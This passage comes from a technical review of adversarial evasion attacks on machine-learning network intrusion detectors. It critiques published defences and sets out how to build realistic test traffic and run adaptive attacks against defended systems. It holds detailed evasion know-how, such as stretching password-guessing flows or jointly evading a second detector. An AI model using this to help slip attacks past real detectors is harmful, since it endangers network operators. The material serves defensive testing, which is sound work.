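Without the second model, the attack transferred well. XGBoost's detection rate for distributed floods fell from 100% to 14% on BoT-IoT and from 96% to 38% on ToN-IoT. For backdoor traffic, the detection rates of all four classifiers fell from over 90% to under 10%. The changes to the traffic were often small. On ToN-IoT, duration changed by an average of 0.10 to 1.05 seconds, depending on the attack type. However, the attacker's training data came from the same test networks as the defender's, which probably helped the attack transfer.

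The second model consists of 13 small models, each of which examines one feature and estimates the probability that the flow has been altered. The defence weights each estimate by that small model's recall on separate data, then combines them in one of two ways. The first, which the researchers call Bayesian fusion, amounts to a weighted average. For example, two small models with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and estimates of 0.9 and 0.2 give a combined probability of 0.62. The other, Dempster–Shafer combination, multiplies the evidence, so agreement between small models strengthens the result.

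The table gives the share of altered flows that evaded detection, averaged over the attacker's four surrogates.

| Defender's classifier | No second model | Bayesian fusion | Dempster–Shafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | 51% | 32% | 32% |
| Random forest | 47% | 33% | 30% |
| Decision tree | 48% | 40% | 37% |
| XGBoost | 36% | 30% | 26% |

On average, Bayesian fusion reduced the attack success rate from about 46% to 34%, and Dempster–Shafer fusion reduced it to 31%. Detection therefore improved by about 12 and 15 percentage points. Debicha and colleagues describe the gain as more than 20%, which is true of the Dempster–Shafer version only as a relative increase.

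One result casts doubt on all of these figures. When the attacker used a random forest against the defender's decision tree, Bayesian fusion reduced the detection rate from 50% to 39%. Adding a filter in front of a classifier should never reduce the total number of attacks stopped, because the classifier still checks everything the filter lets through. Either the test flows differed between the two runs or the figures leave out some attacks the combined system stopped.

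Debicha and colleagues give no false-positive rate for the second model. They argue that performance on benign traffic stays the same because the classifier itself does not change. But if the filter wrongly flags a benign flow, the defender gets a false alarm whatever the classifier would have decided. The weighting could make this worse, because a small model that labelled every flow as altered would have perfect recall and so get the largest possible weight.

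Examining one feature at a time also misses contradictions between features. The edited row from the first section is impossible, but none of its values is suspicious on its own. The attack moves each value it changes towards the benign average, which may make those values look more ordinary.

The second model made detection about 2.3 times slower than a single classifier, a delay the researchers consider acceptable. They also say the defence adapts to different attack strategies, but they trained and tested it on the same attack.

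### How detectors handle unfamiliar attacks

An earlier study, *TAD*, shows what can happen when the attack changes. Debicha, Bauwens and colleagues (2022) attached several adversarial detectors to a neural intrusion detector and combined their decisions. They trained the detectors on one attack at a time, or on an equal mix of four, and then tested them on each attack. The table gives the percentage of samples labelled correctly by the best version, which used Dempster–Shafer combination. Half the samples in each test were clean, so a detector that called everything clean would score 50%.

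| Dataset | Trained on | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | FGSM | 99.9 | 95.4 | 86.8 | 51.0 |
| NSL-KDD | Carlini–Wagner | 61.4 | 54.3 | 80.0 | 93.1 |
| NSL-KDD | All four | 98.2 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 88.9 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | FGSM | 100.0 | 100.0 | 69.4 | 51.1 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | Carlini–Wagner | 99.4 | 95.9 | 89.1 | 96.4 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | All four | 99.9 | 99.8 | 91.7 | 88.4 |

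Detectors trained on FGSM were almost perfect on FGSM but little better than chance on Carlini–Wagner. Training on Carlini–Wagner gave broad protection on CIC-IDS2017 but not on NSL-KDD, so a defender cannot assume that a detector trained on the harder attack will also catch the easier ones. Training on all four attacks worked much better, but those detectors were not tested on an attack they had never seen.

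Combining detectors helped only when they received different information, a condition that also limits voting among classifiers. In one design, the detectors saw the outputs of successive layers of the same network. They made much the same decisions, and combining them gained almost nothing. In the other design, each detector saw a different group of features, and combining them usually beat the individual detectors.

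Detectors with these scores could also raise many false alarms. Those trained and tested on a mixture of all four attacks were right about 96% of the time. If they were equally accurate on clean and altered samples, they would wrongly flag about 4% of benign flows, or 40,000 a day on the example network. The attacks changed only feature values, by at most 10%, and the attacker did not know about the detectors.

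Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *AMDS*, use signals that might reveal an alteration even if its exact pattern is unfamiliar. Their system runs six different classifiers and measures how uncertain their combined prediction is (entropy), how much their predictions differ (disagreement) and how far the flow lies from typical benign traffic (anomaly). It scales each signal to between 0 and 1 and adds them with learned weights:

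suspicion score = α · entropy + β · disagreement + γ · anomaly

The system uses two sets of weights. If the anomaly signal exceeds 0.5, it assumes an attack that shifts the overall distribution of the features, and gives entropy the largest weight. Otherwise, it assumes a gradient-based attack and gives disagreement the largest weight. The system still depends on known attacks because its weights come from examples of them, and Olukola and Rahimi acknowledge that they do not know how well it handles new ones.

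Their main result is an average AUC of 0.942 over seven attacks on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen altered flow gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. It does not depend on an alert threshold, but a working detector needs one, and they chose theirs with a target false-positive rate of 10%. If the system scored every benign flow on the example network, that rate would produce 100,000 false alerts a day.

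In a later test, the system detected only 2.4% of flows altered with FGSM and 1.8% of those altered with a common form of PGD. Those rates are inconsistent with its AUC of 0.943 on both attacks. With that AUC, this generous threshold, which allows a 10% false-positive rate, should have caught at least 43% of the altered flows. The later test must therefore have used a different threshold or procedure.

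One possible explanation is the system's fast path, which accepts the classifiers' majority label without calculating a suspicion score. A flow takes this path if the combined prediction has a confidence above 0.85 and the disagreement is below 0.15. With six classifiers and seven traffic classes, the published formula always gives a disagreement below 0.15, even if every classifier picks a different class. Unless the software rescales the disagreement first, confidence alone decides which flows take the fast path, and an altered flow that is mislabelled with high confidence never gets a suspicion score.

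In the experiment, 76.5% of flows took the fast path, which skips the suspicion score. Judging by the accuracy figures, these flows were probably from the main test set, which had 2,000 clean flows and 3,500 altered ones. If so, at least 63% of the altered flows skipped the score, even if every clean flow did too.

The gradient-based attacks were also weak. An ordinary ensemble classified 95.9% of the FGSM samples correctly, compared with 94.7% for AMDS. AMDS helped more against the two distribution-shift attacks. Accuracy rose from 54.5% to 83.8% on the attack that adds random noise to every feature, and from 49.1% to 55.2% on the one that raises every feature by a small fixed amount. These figures do not directly measure evasion, because labelling a botnet flow as a flood counts as an error even though it would still raise an alert.

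On clean traffic, accuracy fell from 98.3% to 96.3%, so errors more than doubled. On UNSW-NB15, AMDS gave no improvement under the same attack limit (52.7% against 52.9% for the ordinary ensemble), and under a weaker attack it was only half a percentage point ahead. Olukola and Rahimi also tried two attacks designed to lower the suspicion score and report a 4.2% success rate for the stronger one. That figure equals the ordinary ensemble's error rate in the same test, in which AMDS misclassified 5.6%.

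Some defences flag a suspicious flow and then try to restore the original, which researchers call purification. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025) describes one called TND. It first uses a fast similarity search to find samples that may have been altered, then passes them through an autoencoder trained to remove noise, and finally classifies the result. This assumes that an altered flow still contains enough information to recover the original. A delayed attack may have exactly the same features as a slow benign flow, and the autoencoder must then give both the same output. If that output looks like the original attack, the benign flow causes a false alarm, and if it looks benign, the attack gets through. Ennaji and colleagues note that TND can misclassify benign traffic, needs its threshold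 adjusted manually when traffic changes, and may fail against new attacks.

### Recognising a search from its queries

A query detector looks for patterns across many flows. An attacker who learns from pass-or-fail results tries many versions of a flow, which may each look harmless but together form an unusually tight group. If a flow lasts 10 seconds and the attacker may change its duration by up to 20%, the limit in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, every version lasts between 8 and 12 seconds. The other features stay equally close to their starting values.

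Zhang and colleagues' framework, TIKI-TAKA, includes a query detector that uses a similarity encoder to compare incoming flows. Such an encoder generally converts each flow into a short list of numbers, so that similar flows get similar lists. The defender stores the recent lists and raises an alert when too many of them are close together. For example, the alert might trigger when a flow has 50 close matches among the last million.

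This rule assumes that the attacker sends the probes quickly enough for the detector to hold them all in memory. On a network with a million flows a day, the example detector stores about one day of traffic. An attacker who sends only 36 probes a day, as in the earlier example, never reaches 50 matches. A detector that stored traffic for longer would catch this attacker but would also collect more ordinary traffic. An attacker could also start from several malicious flows, so the probes form several smaller groups.

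Ordinary software produces many similar flows too. A monitoring program that checks a server every minute makes 1,440 nearly identical connections a day, far more than the slow attacker. The defender can exempt known programs, but an attacker who imitates one or takes over its machine may be exempted too. Counting only flows that the classifier scores close to its threshold would reduce false alarms, but would miss probes that score far from it.

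Zhang and colleagues claim that their three defences together achieve nearly 100% detection for most types of malicious traffic. This combined result does not show how much the query detector contributes. Because the claim covers most types, not all, it could also be true if the query detector did little for the two types that voting protected least.

A query detector cannot detect a search that takes place entirely on a surrogate. Debicha and colleagues' Internet-of-Things attack may test up to 70 versions of one flow on the attacker's own classifier, usually in less than two seconds, but it sends only the final version to the real network. If the attack is a flood, the altered flows may still resemble each other closely enough to trigger an alert, but the alert would be caused by the flood's normal repetition rather than the search. If the attack is a single altered backdoor connection,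 the detector would have nothing to compare it with.

### Adding noise to what the attacker learns

Ennaji and colleagues' own defence, Adaptive Feature Poisoning (AFP), is meant to make attackers draw the wrong conclusions from their probes. It adds noise to the feature values before they reach the classifier. Despite its name, it does not alter the training data.

AFP begins by recording normal traffic features, such as duration, bytes per second and packets per second, along with the system's response time and processor use. It then looks for sudden changes in the system measurements, which might indicate probing. If it finds one, it compares recent traffic with the normal profile and adds the most noise to the features that have changed most:

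ε = ε_base + α · δ

δ measures how far a feature has moved from its normal profile, α controls how strongly AFP responds, and ε is the most AFP may add to or subtract from the feature. If ε_base is 3 bytes, α is 2 and δ is 5, then ε is 13, so AFP could change a packet size of 600 bytes to any value between 587 and 613.

This approach assumes that probing changes the system measurements. A scheduled backup could cause a similar change without an attacker, and a few dozen probes a day on a busy network might cause no visible change. AFP would also have little effect on an attacker who prepared everything on a surrogate, unless the noise happened to change the classifier's decision on the final traffic.

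Suppose AFP adds a random amount between −0.02 and 0.02 to each scaled rate in the toy classifier example. The edited row from the first section, which scored 0.45, would then trigger an alert about one time in eight. An attacker searching close to the threshold would get some inconsistent results, but could repeat each probe and use the most common result. The delayed flow, which scored 0.33, is too far below the threshold for this noise to trigger an alert. NetMasquerade, which learns from pass-or-fail feedback, also remained effective when a small share of that feedback was wrong.

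Ennaji and colleagues tested AFP against three attacks, using a random forest and 1,314,720 flows from CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The silent probing attack makes small changes and watches for indirect signs of how the detector responds. The transfer attack uses a surrogate model, and the boundary attack searches for small changes that alter the classifier's decision. Ennaji and colleagues emphasise accuracy, which rose in all three cases, but the share of attacks that evaded detection rose too.

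| Attack | Accuracy before AFP | Accuracy with AFP | Evasion before AFP | Evasion with AFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent probing | 85.2% | 89.1% | 82% | 97% |
| Transfer | 25.5% | 61.5% | 5% | 58% |
| Boundary | 17.0% | 90.0% | 90% | 99% |

Accuracy can rise while detection gets worse because most of the flows are benign. In the full test set, 89.06% were benign, so a detector that never raised an alert would be 89.06% accurate, the same as AFP after silent probing. AFP's accuracy rose because it raised fewer false alarms, even though it missed almost every attack.

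The transfer attack achieved little evasion against the undefended detector, which caught 95% of the malicious flows but also flagged 83% of the benign ones. AFP reduced the false alarms but increased evasion from 5% to 58%. The paper's text gives an accuracy of 89.1% for this case, but the table gives 61.5%.

The boundary test used only 100 flows, and its figures are inconsistent. A recall that rounds to 0.01 is possible only if at least 67 of the flows were malicious. Missing all but one of those would limit accuracy to 34%, but the reported accuracy is 90%. Ennaji and colleagues say that AFP significantly restored detection in this test, but in their tables recall fell from 0.10 to 0.01.

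They also report that AFP had almost no effect on normal detection. With AFP switched on selectively, the random forest wrongly flagged 4,861 benign flows (a false-positive rate of about 0.42%) and missed 4,965 of 143,849 attacks. Its accuracy was 99.25%, the same as without AFP. Almost all of the false alarms came from the original classifier. AFP disturbed only 100 flows, so even if it had caused an error on every one, accuracy would have fallen by less than 0.01 percentage points.

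Disturbing 100 flows cannot explain both AFP's small downside and its improvement under attack. Raising accuracy under silent probing from 85.2% to 89.1% required about 50,000 more correct decisions, so the attack results probably come from a version of AFP that disturbed far more traffic. Ennaji and colleagues warn that running AFP all the time risks pushing every attack into the benign class, and their results under attack closely resemble that outcome. A defender should measure false alarms and missed attacks using the same settings with and without an attacker.

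Ennaji and colleagues call AFP "attack-agnostic" and "undetectable". Their experiments contradict the first claim if it means that AFP reduces evasion by any attack, since evasion rose in all three tests. They did not have an attacker look for the noise to test the second claim. They also say that AFP changes only features that do not directly affect the classifier's decision. If the decision never changes, an attacker who sees only pass or fail learns as much as before. If it does change, the attacker may notice that identical probes get different results, although lost packets could also cause this.

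A defender can check this by sending the same malicious flow 100 times with AFP running and recording how often it passes. If the result never varies, the noise is not disrupting pass-or-fail feedback for that flow. If it varies, the defender should repeat the test with flows closer to and further from the threshold, and count how many more attacks get through because of the noise.

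## Building realistic test traffic

Defenders who test a detector themselves need altered samples that could occur on a network. Many published tests do not meet this standard. Alatawi's, for example, did not require altered rows to correspond to real traffic. The table lists five checks for altered samples, roughly from least to most demanding. A sample that gets past the detector should count as an evasion only if it passes all five.

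| Check | Example of a sample that fails |
|---|---|
| Field values | A flow with 40.3 packets |
| Arithmetic | 40 packets in 2 seconds, at 1 packet per second |
| Protocol | A UDP flow that contains TCP connection requests |
| Re-extraction | Altered packets whose extracted features no longer evade the detector |
| Function | Password-guessing traffic whose guesses never reach the server |

### Field values and arithmetic

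Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, corrects the feature values after every alteration by keeping each within the range of the training data, rounding counts to whole numbers, and putting each minimum, mean and maximum in the right order. The attack may change only 42 of the 82 features, none of which describe the server's replies.

Zaro also converts the attack's limits into ordinary units. The features are on a logarithmic scale, where a limit of ε = 0.2 lets a typical feature grow by a factor of about 1.9, and a limit of 0.5 by a factor of about 5. A defender can compare these factors with the attacker specification. If the specification lets an attack take at most twice as long, a limit of 0.2 is about right and 0.5 is too loose.

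The values in a row can each be valid but inconsistent with one another. Suppose an attack changes only the packet rate of the password guesser's flow, from 20 packets per second to 1. The toy classifier's score falls below the alert threshold of 0.5, but a flow with 40 packets in 2 seconds cannot have a rate of 1 per second. The table shows two ways to repair the row.

| | Original flow | Edited row | Rate recalculated | Duration recalculated |
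|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 2 s | 2 s | 2 s | 40 s |
| Packets | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Bytes | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Packets per second | 20 | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| Bytes per second | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 150 |
| Score | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.05 |

Recalculating the rate restores the original row, and the evasion disappears. Keeping the edited rate requires a 40-second flow, which evades the classifier but takes 20 times as long as the original, far longer than the example specification allows. The edited row is therefore not evidence of a usable attack. Rejecting it does not prove the detector safe, because a 4-second version of the flow also evades detection and stays within the limit.

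Genuine rows satisfy several such equations at once. *Towards a Privacy-preserving Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection in Data Distribution Services* (2021) prints a CICFlowMeter row with 760 packets, 77,780 bytes, 6.581557 packets per second and 673.5704 bytes per second. Dividing either total by its rate gives a duration of 115.474 seconds, and dividing that by the 759 gaps between packets gives the recorded mean gap of 0.152 seconds. However, the printed duration is rounded to 115 seconds, which would imply 6.609 packets per second, so a strict check would reject this genuine row. Defenders should run the checks on unrounded values and confirm that unaltered traffic passes.

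### How many successful evasions are impossible

In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, presented at the Brazilian cybersecurity symposium SBSeg, Espindola, Santin and colleagues (2026) measured how often evasions in feature space break such rules. Their neural network, trained on UNSW-NB15, detected 4,788 of 4,937 denial-of-service flows. They attacked these flows with FGSM and PGD, changing timing features, volume features (such as byte counts and packet lengths) or both. The largest perturbation limit was 0.1, with each feature scaled so that its training range was 1.

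They then applied eight consistency checks. Three compare pairs of fields that should contain the same byte total, and one compares the variance of packet length with the square of its standard deviation. Three more require a mean packet length to lie between the minimum and the maximum, and the eighth requires reply features to be zero in a flow without replies. Every unaltered flow passed the checks that applied to it. The table gives the results at the largest limit. The last column, calculated from the study's counts, includes only evasions that broke no check.

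| Features changed | Method | ASR | Evasions that broke a check | ASR without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | FGSM | 61.45% | 58 of 2,942 | 60.23% |
| Timing | PGD | 59.98% | 1,618 of 2,872 | 26.19% |
| Volume | FGSM | 72.41% | 3,422 of 3,467 | 0.94% |
| Volume | PGD | 81.35% | 3,894 of 3,895 | 0.02% |
| Both | FGSM | 60.78% | 2,867 of 2,910 | 0.90% |
| Both | PGD | 80.85% | 3,865 of 3,871 | 0.13% |

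The most successful attack, PGD on volume features, produced only one evasion that passed every check, out of 4,788 flows. This count may understate how often an attacker could disguise a flow by changing its volume, because the attacks did not try to satisfy the checks. An attack that kept the duplicate byte totals equal might often have succeeded. An ASR measured on feature rows shows how sensitive the classifier is to changes in its inputs, but not how often real traffic could produce those changes.

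The timing results may still include many impossible rows. None of the eight checks compares one timing feature with another, so a row whose average gap between replies exceeded its longest gap would pass. All the timing violations the study found came from flows that had no replies but had acquired reply timings.

Espindola and colleagues also measured how much each attack changed the correlations between features across all flows. PGD on volume features changed them by only 0.06 on average, even though almost all the flows it got past the detector were impossible. FGSM on timing features changed them by 0.20 but broke few checks. Correlations describe the dataset as a whole, so they can stay almost the same while individual flows become impossible. A test set with realistic overall statistics still needs checks on each flow.

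### From altered packets back to features

Rows that pass the arithmetic checks can still break protocol rules, and so can altered packets. Han and colleagues required their inserted packets to leave the connection intact and draw no reply from the victim. The second condition keeps the attack inconspicuous. It also makes the test valid, because if an inserted packet drew a reply, the replies in the original recording would no longer match what the victim would send.

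The next step is to run the altered packets through the detector's own extractor and score the resulting features. Espindola and colleagues re-extracted features from packets with altered timing, length or both, and every resulting flow passed their checks. This is expected, because two byte totals calculated from the same packets should agree. The researchers did not measure how often these flows evaded the detector, so the experiment does not show how far a realistic ASR would fall below the ones in the table.

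The test must use the same version of the feature extractor throughout. According to *ConCap* (2025), which describes a traffic generator, the extractor CICFlowMeter received over 30 updates in the two years after October 2022, some of which changed its features. If the clean and altered flows came from different versions, the update might change the detector's scores even if the attack did not. Defenders can rule this out by running unaltered packets through the same process and confirming that their scores stay the same.

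Delays can also change how an extractor groups packets into flows, so a connection with a long pause might become two rows. This was one reason Espindola and colleagues could not match their original and re-extracted flows one to one. A defender who records which attack each packet belongs to before altering the traffic can still trace the resulting flows back to their attacks.

### Whether the attack still works

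Han and colleagues used virtual machines and containers to build a test environment for each of their six attacks, then replayed the original and altered traffic in it. The table compares the two versions by effect, malicious behaviour and efficiency (the time taken). For the floods, they used bandwidth to measure both malicious behaviour and efficiency.

| Attack | Effect | Malicious behaviour | Efficiency, before and after |
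|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | Found the same 8 devices | Same 8,500 scans | 0.80 s and 2.36 s |
| Port scan | Found the same 3 open ports | Same 4,810 scans | 6.55 s and 26.89 s |
| Password guessing | Not measured | Same 60 attempts | 2.83 s and 11.26 s |
| Fuzzing | Not measured | Same 5,353 malformed inputs | 3.81 s and 2.90 s |
| SSDP flood | Not measured | Bandwidth fell by 39% | Measured by bandwidth |
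| DDoS | Not measured | Bandwidth fell by 36% | Measured by bandwidth |

They conclude that the effect stayed the same in every case, but they observed it in only two. For the other four, they lacked details of the victim, such as the correct password. The conclusion is reasonable for password guessing, since the altered traffic contained every original guess. It is weaker for the floods, because a server that fails at the original bandwidth might cope if the bandwidth were a third lower.

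All the delays stayed within the attack's limit of five times the original duration. A limit of twice the original duration would have ruled out the altered botnet scan, port scan and password guessing.

Replayed packets also cannot adapt if the server responds differently from the one in the recording. A defender can get stronger evidence by running the attack live against an isolated test server and altering the traffic as it is sent. The server should be set up so that success is easy to recognise, for example with an account whose password is on the guesser's list.

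### Faults in the original data

Altered samples keep the faults of the original traffic. *NetSentry* (2022) reports that two attack types in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, FTP password guessing and a slow denial-of-service attack, contain only packets that open or reset connections. No guesses reached the server in the FTP traffic, so testing a defence on altered versions of it shows little about how well the defence detects password guessing. *NetSentry* removed both types and recorded new password-guessing traffic.

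Researchers also found that the published features of CIC-IDS2017, an earlier dataset from the same institute, contained extraction errors. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen examined that dataset in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, and Liu, Engelen and colleagues extended the work to CSE-CIC-IDS2018 in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (2022). According to the survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), researchers repaired CICFlowMeter and reran it on the original packets to produce improved versions of both datasets.

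Defenders who use CSE-CIC-IDS2018 should choose the corrected version, but its new features and labels don't change how the test network generated the traffic. FKIE-CAD's dataset catalogue entry, *CSE-CIC-IDS2018*, warns that simulation artefacts make detection artificially easy in some cases. Studies that use the corrected data also differ in how they handle flows labelled "attempted", in which an attack did not deliver its malicious content. Zaro counts these flows as benign, while *ConCap* removes them, so two results on the corrected data may come from different test sets.

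Some labels are wrong because they describe a machine or a period of time instead of an individual flow. If one address launched every attack, researchers can label all its traffic malicious automatically, but this also mislabels any harmless connections it made. In *SoK*, Huang and Yang (2026) call this coarse inheritance and report it in 6 of 14 encrypted-traffic benchmarks, most of which are for identifying applications, not attacks.

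Huang and Yang's audit also measures how much the labels limit a classifier's performance. If two flows have identical features but different labels, a classifier that uses only those features must get one of them wrong. Suppose a test set has 100 malicious and 100 benign flows, and 40 of each, 80 in total, have the same feature values. The classifier has to give all 80 the same label, so its balanced accuracy (the average recall over the two classes) cannot exceed 80%.

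They calculated this ceiling using each flow's protocol, packet count, and first 20 payload lengths and directions. It ranged from 56% to 76% for the public benchmarks with inherited labels, and from 90% to almost 100% for those labelled connection by connection. Differences in difficulty may explain some of that gap. A defender can calculate the ceiling before training a detector. If the detector later scores above the ceiling for its stated features on the same flows, it may have used information it should not have had.

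That information often identifies a machine. In USTC-TFC2016, which mixes malware with ordinary applications, Huang and Yang could predict a flow's class from its hardware address alone with 44% balanced accuracy, against 5% by chance. An attacker could remove this clue by using a different machine, without changing the attack.

*ConCap* removes addresses, timestamps, flow identifiers and the initial window size, a connection setting that often depends on the operating system. Zaro keeps the window size as a feature and does not let the evasion attack change it. Only four machines launched the attacks in CIC-IDS2017, so this setting might help to identify them. If it does, some of the resistance to evasion that Zaro measured could come from recognising those machines rather than malicious behaviour.

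If duplicate flows appear in both the training and test data, the detector can recognise them without having learned anything general. Zaro removed 384,774 of the 2,099,971 flows (18%) in the corrected CIC-IDS2017 because they were exact duplicates or because the same features appeared under several labels.

### Splitting the data by time

Removing exact duplicates still leaves near-duplicates, because one attack session can produce thousands of similar flows. A random split puts some of these flows in the training data and others in the test data. Zaro compared a random split with one that used the earliest 70% of each traffic type for training and the rest for testing. The table lists the random-split results first, then the time-ordered results. The altered attacks are the most successful ones within a limit of ε = 0.2.

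| Classifier | Unaltered attacks missed | Altered attacks missed | Benign flows flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.0%, 0.5% | 0.2%, 1.5% | 1.0%, 1.6% |
| XGBoost | 0.0%, 0.2% | 0.2%, 1.8% | 1.0%, 1.4% |
| Convolutional network | 0.1%, 3.8% | 9.1%, 19.7% | 1.0%, 1.6% |

With the time-ordered split, the convolutional network missed more than twice as many altered attacks. All three classifiers also raised more false alarms than the 1% their thresholds were set to allow. On a network with a million benign flows a day, this would add 4,000 to 6,000 false alarms daily.

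A real detector learns from past traffic and is used on later traffic, so the time-ordered results are the better guide. They may still overstate performance, because the earlier and later flows of each type could come from the same attack session. Holding out whole days or attack sessions would be a stricter test. Each altered flow should also stay on the same side of the train-test split as its original, or the detector may train on a close copy of a test sample.

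### Testing on a second network

A time-ordered split still uses data from one network, so it can miss shortcuts like those the XGBoost tests on a second dataset exposed. To repeat such a test, the defender needs two datasets with the same features. In *NetFlow Datasets for Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Sarhan et al. (2020) proposed a common feature set because those of public datasets differed so much. If packet captures are available for both datasets, the defender can use the same tool to extract features from each.

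In the preprint *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of AI Intrusion Detection Systems Using Automated Traffic Generation*, Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi trained four classifiers on CIC-IDS2017 and tested them on one day of CSE-CIC-IDS2018. On unaltered traffic, accuracy was 72% for a random forest, 67% for a feed-forward neural network, 8% for logistic regression and 4% for a convolutional network. About 72.6% of that day's flows were benign, so the random forest was no more accurate than a detector that never raised an alert.

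They then applied changes designed on a CIC-IDS2017 surrogate, and almost none of the random forest's decisions changed. They take this as evidence that the attack did not transfer between datasets, but if the forest was already labelling nearly everything benign, there were almost no detections left to evade. The convolutional network's accuracy rose under attack, from 4% to as much as 35%. Attack results on a second network are hard to interpret unless the detector already works on that network's unaltered traffic.

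An accuracy of 4% may also be due to a mistake in the test. With this mix of traffic, the network must have flagged about 95% of benign flows and missed at least 86% of attacks. A different network could cause this, but so could a mismatch in features, scaling or labels, which the defender should rule out first.

### What cheap feature-space tests can do

Tests that edit feature rows are still useful because they are fast. Zaro's main experiment covered four classifiers, several attacks and five repetitions, and took 76 minutes with one graphics card. A defender can use such tests to compare many models and find sensitive features before building a test network. For tree-based classifiers, Zaro also ran an exact search for rows that evade detection within the limits, and this search confirmed the results of the faster attacks.

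Tests of evasion have to measure how many attacks the detector misses. On CIC-IDS2017, Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi describe their random forest as robust because its accuracy stayed at 80.49% under both FGSM and PGD, at every perturbation limit they tried. About 80% of the flows in the original dataset are benign, so a detector that missed every attack would have much the same accuracy. The feed-forward network seemed far weaker, at 35% accuracy under PGD, but with this mix of traffic most of its errors must have been on benign flows. Ranking the two models by accuracy could therefore put the worse one first. Their ASRs on malicious flows would show which was easier to evade.

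Even a well-designed feature-space test cannot show that packets could produce the altered rows or that the attack would still work, and it does not cover real changes outside its limits. The same changes therefore need to be tried on real packets, whether the detector does well or badly. Resistance to altered versions of known attacks is also little evidence that a detector will catch new ones. In Zaro's experiments, XGBoost caught 99.7% of altered known attacks but, on average, only 40.2% of attacks of a type left out of its training.

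## Testing against an attacker who adapts to the defence

Testers usually create altered samples by searching for ways past the undefended detector. Replaying those samples after adding a defence overstates its protection, because they were not designed to get past the defended detector. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack against it, so the tester has to do the same.

The password guesser shows the difference. Suppose adversarial training changes the constant in the toy classifier from −3.2 to −2.2, as in the earlier example. The 4-second version of the flow, which used to score 0.33, now scores 0.57 and triggers an alert. In a replay, the defence would therefore seem to have solved the problem, but a new search would turn up a 5-second version that scores 0.45 and gets through. The defence still helps, because the guesser now has to stretch the flow to about 4.5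 seconds instead of 3.1. That stops an attacker who can only double the original 2 seconds, but not one who can triple them.

### Lessons from image classification

Adaptive testing became established in research on image classifiers. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten published methods for detecting altered images and defeated all of them with new attack objectives that took the detection method into account.

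*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) studied nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven worked by making the classifier's gradient useless to an attacker, which left the underlying weakness in place. New attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly.

One of the defences that failed, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, brightnesses of 0.42 and 0.44 both become four ones and six zeros. Most tiny changes therefore have no effect on the classifier's input, and the gradient gives the attack no direction to follow. The designers' own attack left a network with this encoding at 50% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues replaced the steps with a smooth curve when calculating the gradient, and their attack reduced accuracy to 0%.

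By 2020, researchers commonly tried adaptive attacks on their own defences, but these attacks were often not very effective. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen published defences, most of which had already undergone some adaptive testing.

These results come from images, and an attacker can change pixels much more freely than network traffic. The same testing method applies to traffic, but the results do not prove that similar defences fail there.

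### How to run the test

The tester first writes down the assumption the defence relies on, such as "altered flows look different from ordinary ones" or "the attacker cannot change the replies". The tester then looks for a permitted change to the traffic that makes the assumption false.

The tester also needs a private copy of the whole defended system, including the feature extractor, the classifier, any added detectors, and their scores and thresholds. Few attackers have this much access, but they can keep trying for as long as the detector stays in use, while a tester may have only a few weeks. The extra access partly makes up for the shorter time. The tester can then repeat the exercise with only the access listed in the attacker specification, to measure how well that attacker can exploit the weaknesses found in the first test.

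Both tests need a new search against the defended system. As described earlier, a replay alone would have made Zhang and colleagues' retrained detector look much more robust than it was.

If the defence includes a second detector, the search has to evade both models at once. One suitable objective is:

minimise max(C(E(t̂)) − h, D(E(t̂)) − k), over all t̂ in M_s(t)

As before, t̂ is an altered version of the traffic t, and M_s(t) contains the alterations that keep the attack working. E is the feature extractor. C gives the classifier's score, which has alert threshold h, and D gives the second detector's score, which has alert threshold k. The attack evades the system only if both scores are below their thresholds. The next table uses the original toy classifier, invented scores for a second detector, and thresholds of 0.5 for both.

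| Duration | Classifier's score | Second detector's score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s (unaltered) | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| 3.3 s | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 4 s | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 6 s | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A search against only the classifier finds the 6-second version, which the second detector catches, so the tester might conclude that the combination works. But a search that minimises the higher of the two scores finds the 3.3-second version, which evades both.

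The tester repeats the search with several attacks at several budgets and records the strongest result for each sample. Suppose one attack gets 30 of 100 flows past the detector, another gets 25 past, and 10 flows are in both groups. The average attack success rate (ASR) is 27.5%, but 45% of the flows can evade detection. An average can hide a serious weakness, as it did for Alatawi's adversarially trained ensemble, which one of the eight attacks could still evade. The 45% figure assumes the attacker can find out which attack works on each flow. An attacker without feedback has to guess, so the report should also list each attack's result separately.

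Testing a randomised defence also requires repeating the final version of each attack to measure how often it gets past the detector, because a single attempt might succeed or fail by luck.

### What adaptation means for each defence

To test feature removal, the tester looks for realistic ways to change the remaining features. An outside attacker might be able to change the source port or the number of recent connections, and a botnet operator can also change the replies. Any surrogate should be trained on the reduced feature set, because one that also used the deleted features would direct the search towards changes that no longer affect the detector.

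Adversarial training relies on the training samples resembling future attacks. The tester therefore attacks the retrained classifier with methods left out of its training, and starts each search from several versions of the flow. A search that always starts from the same version may keep producing the kind of sample the classifier has learned to recognise.

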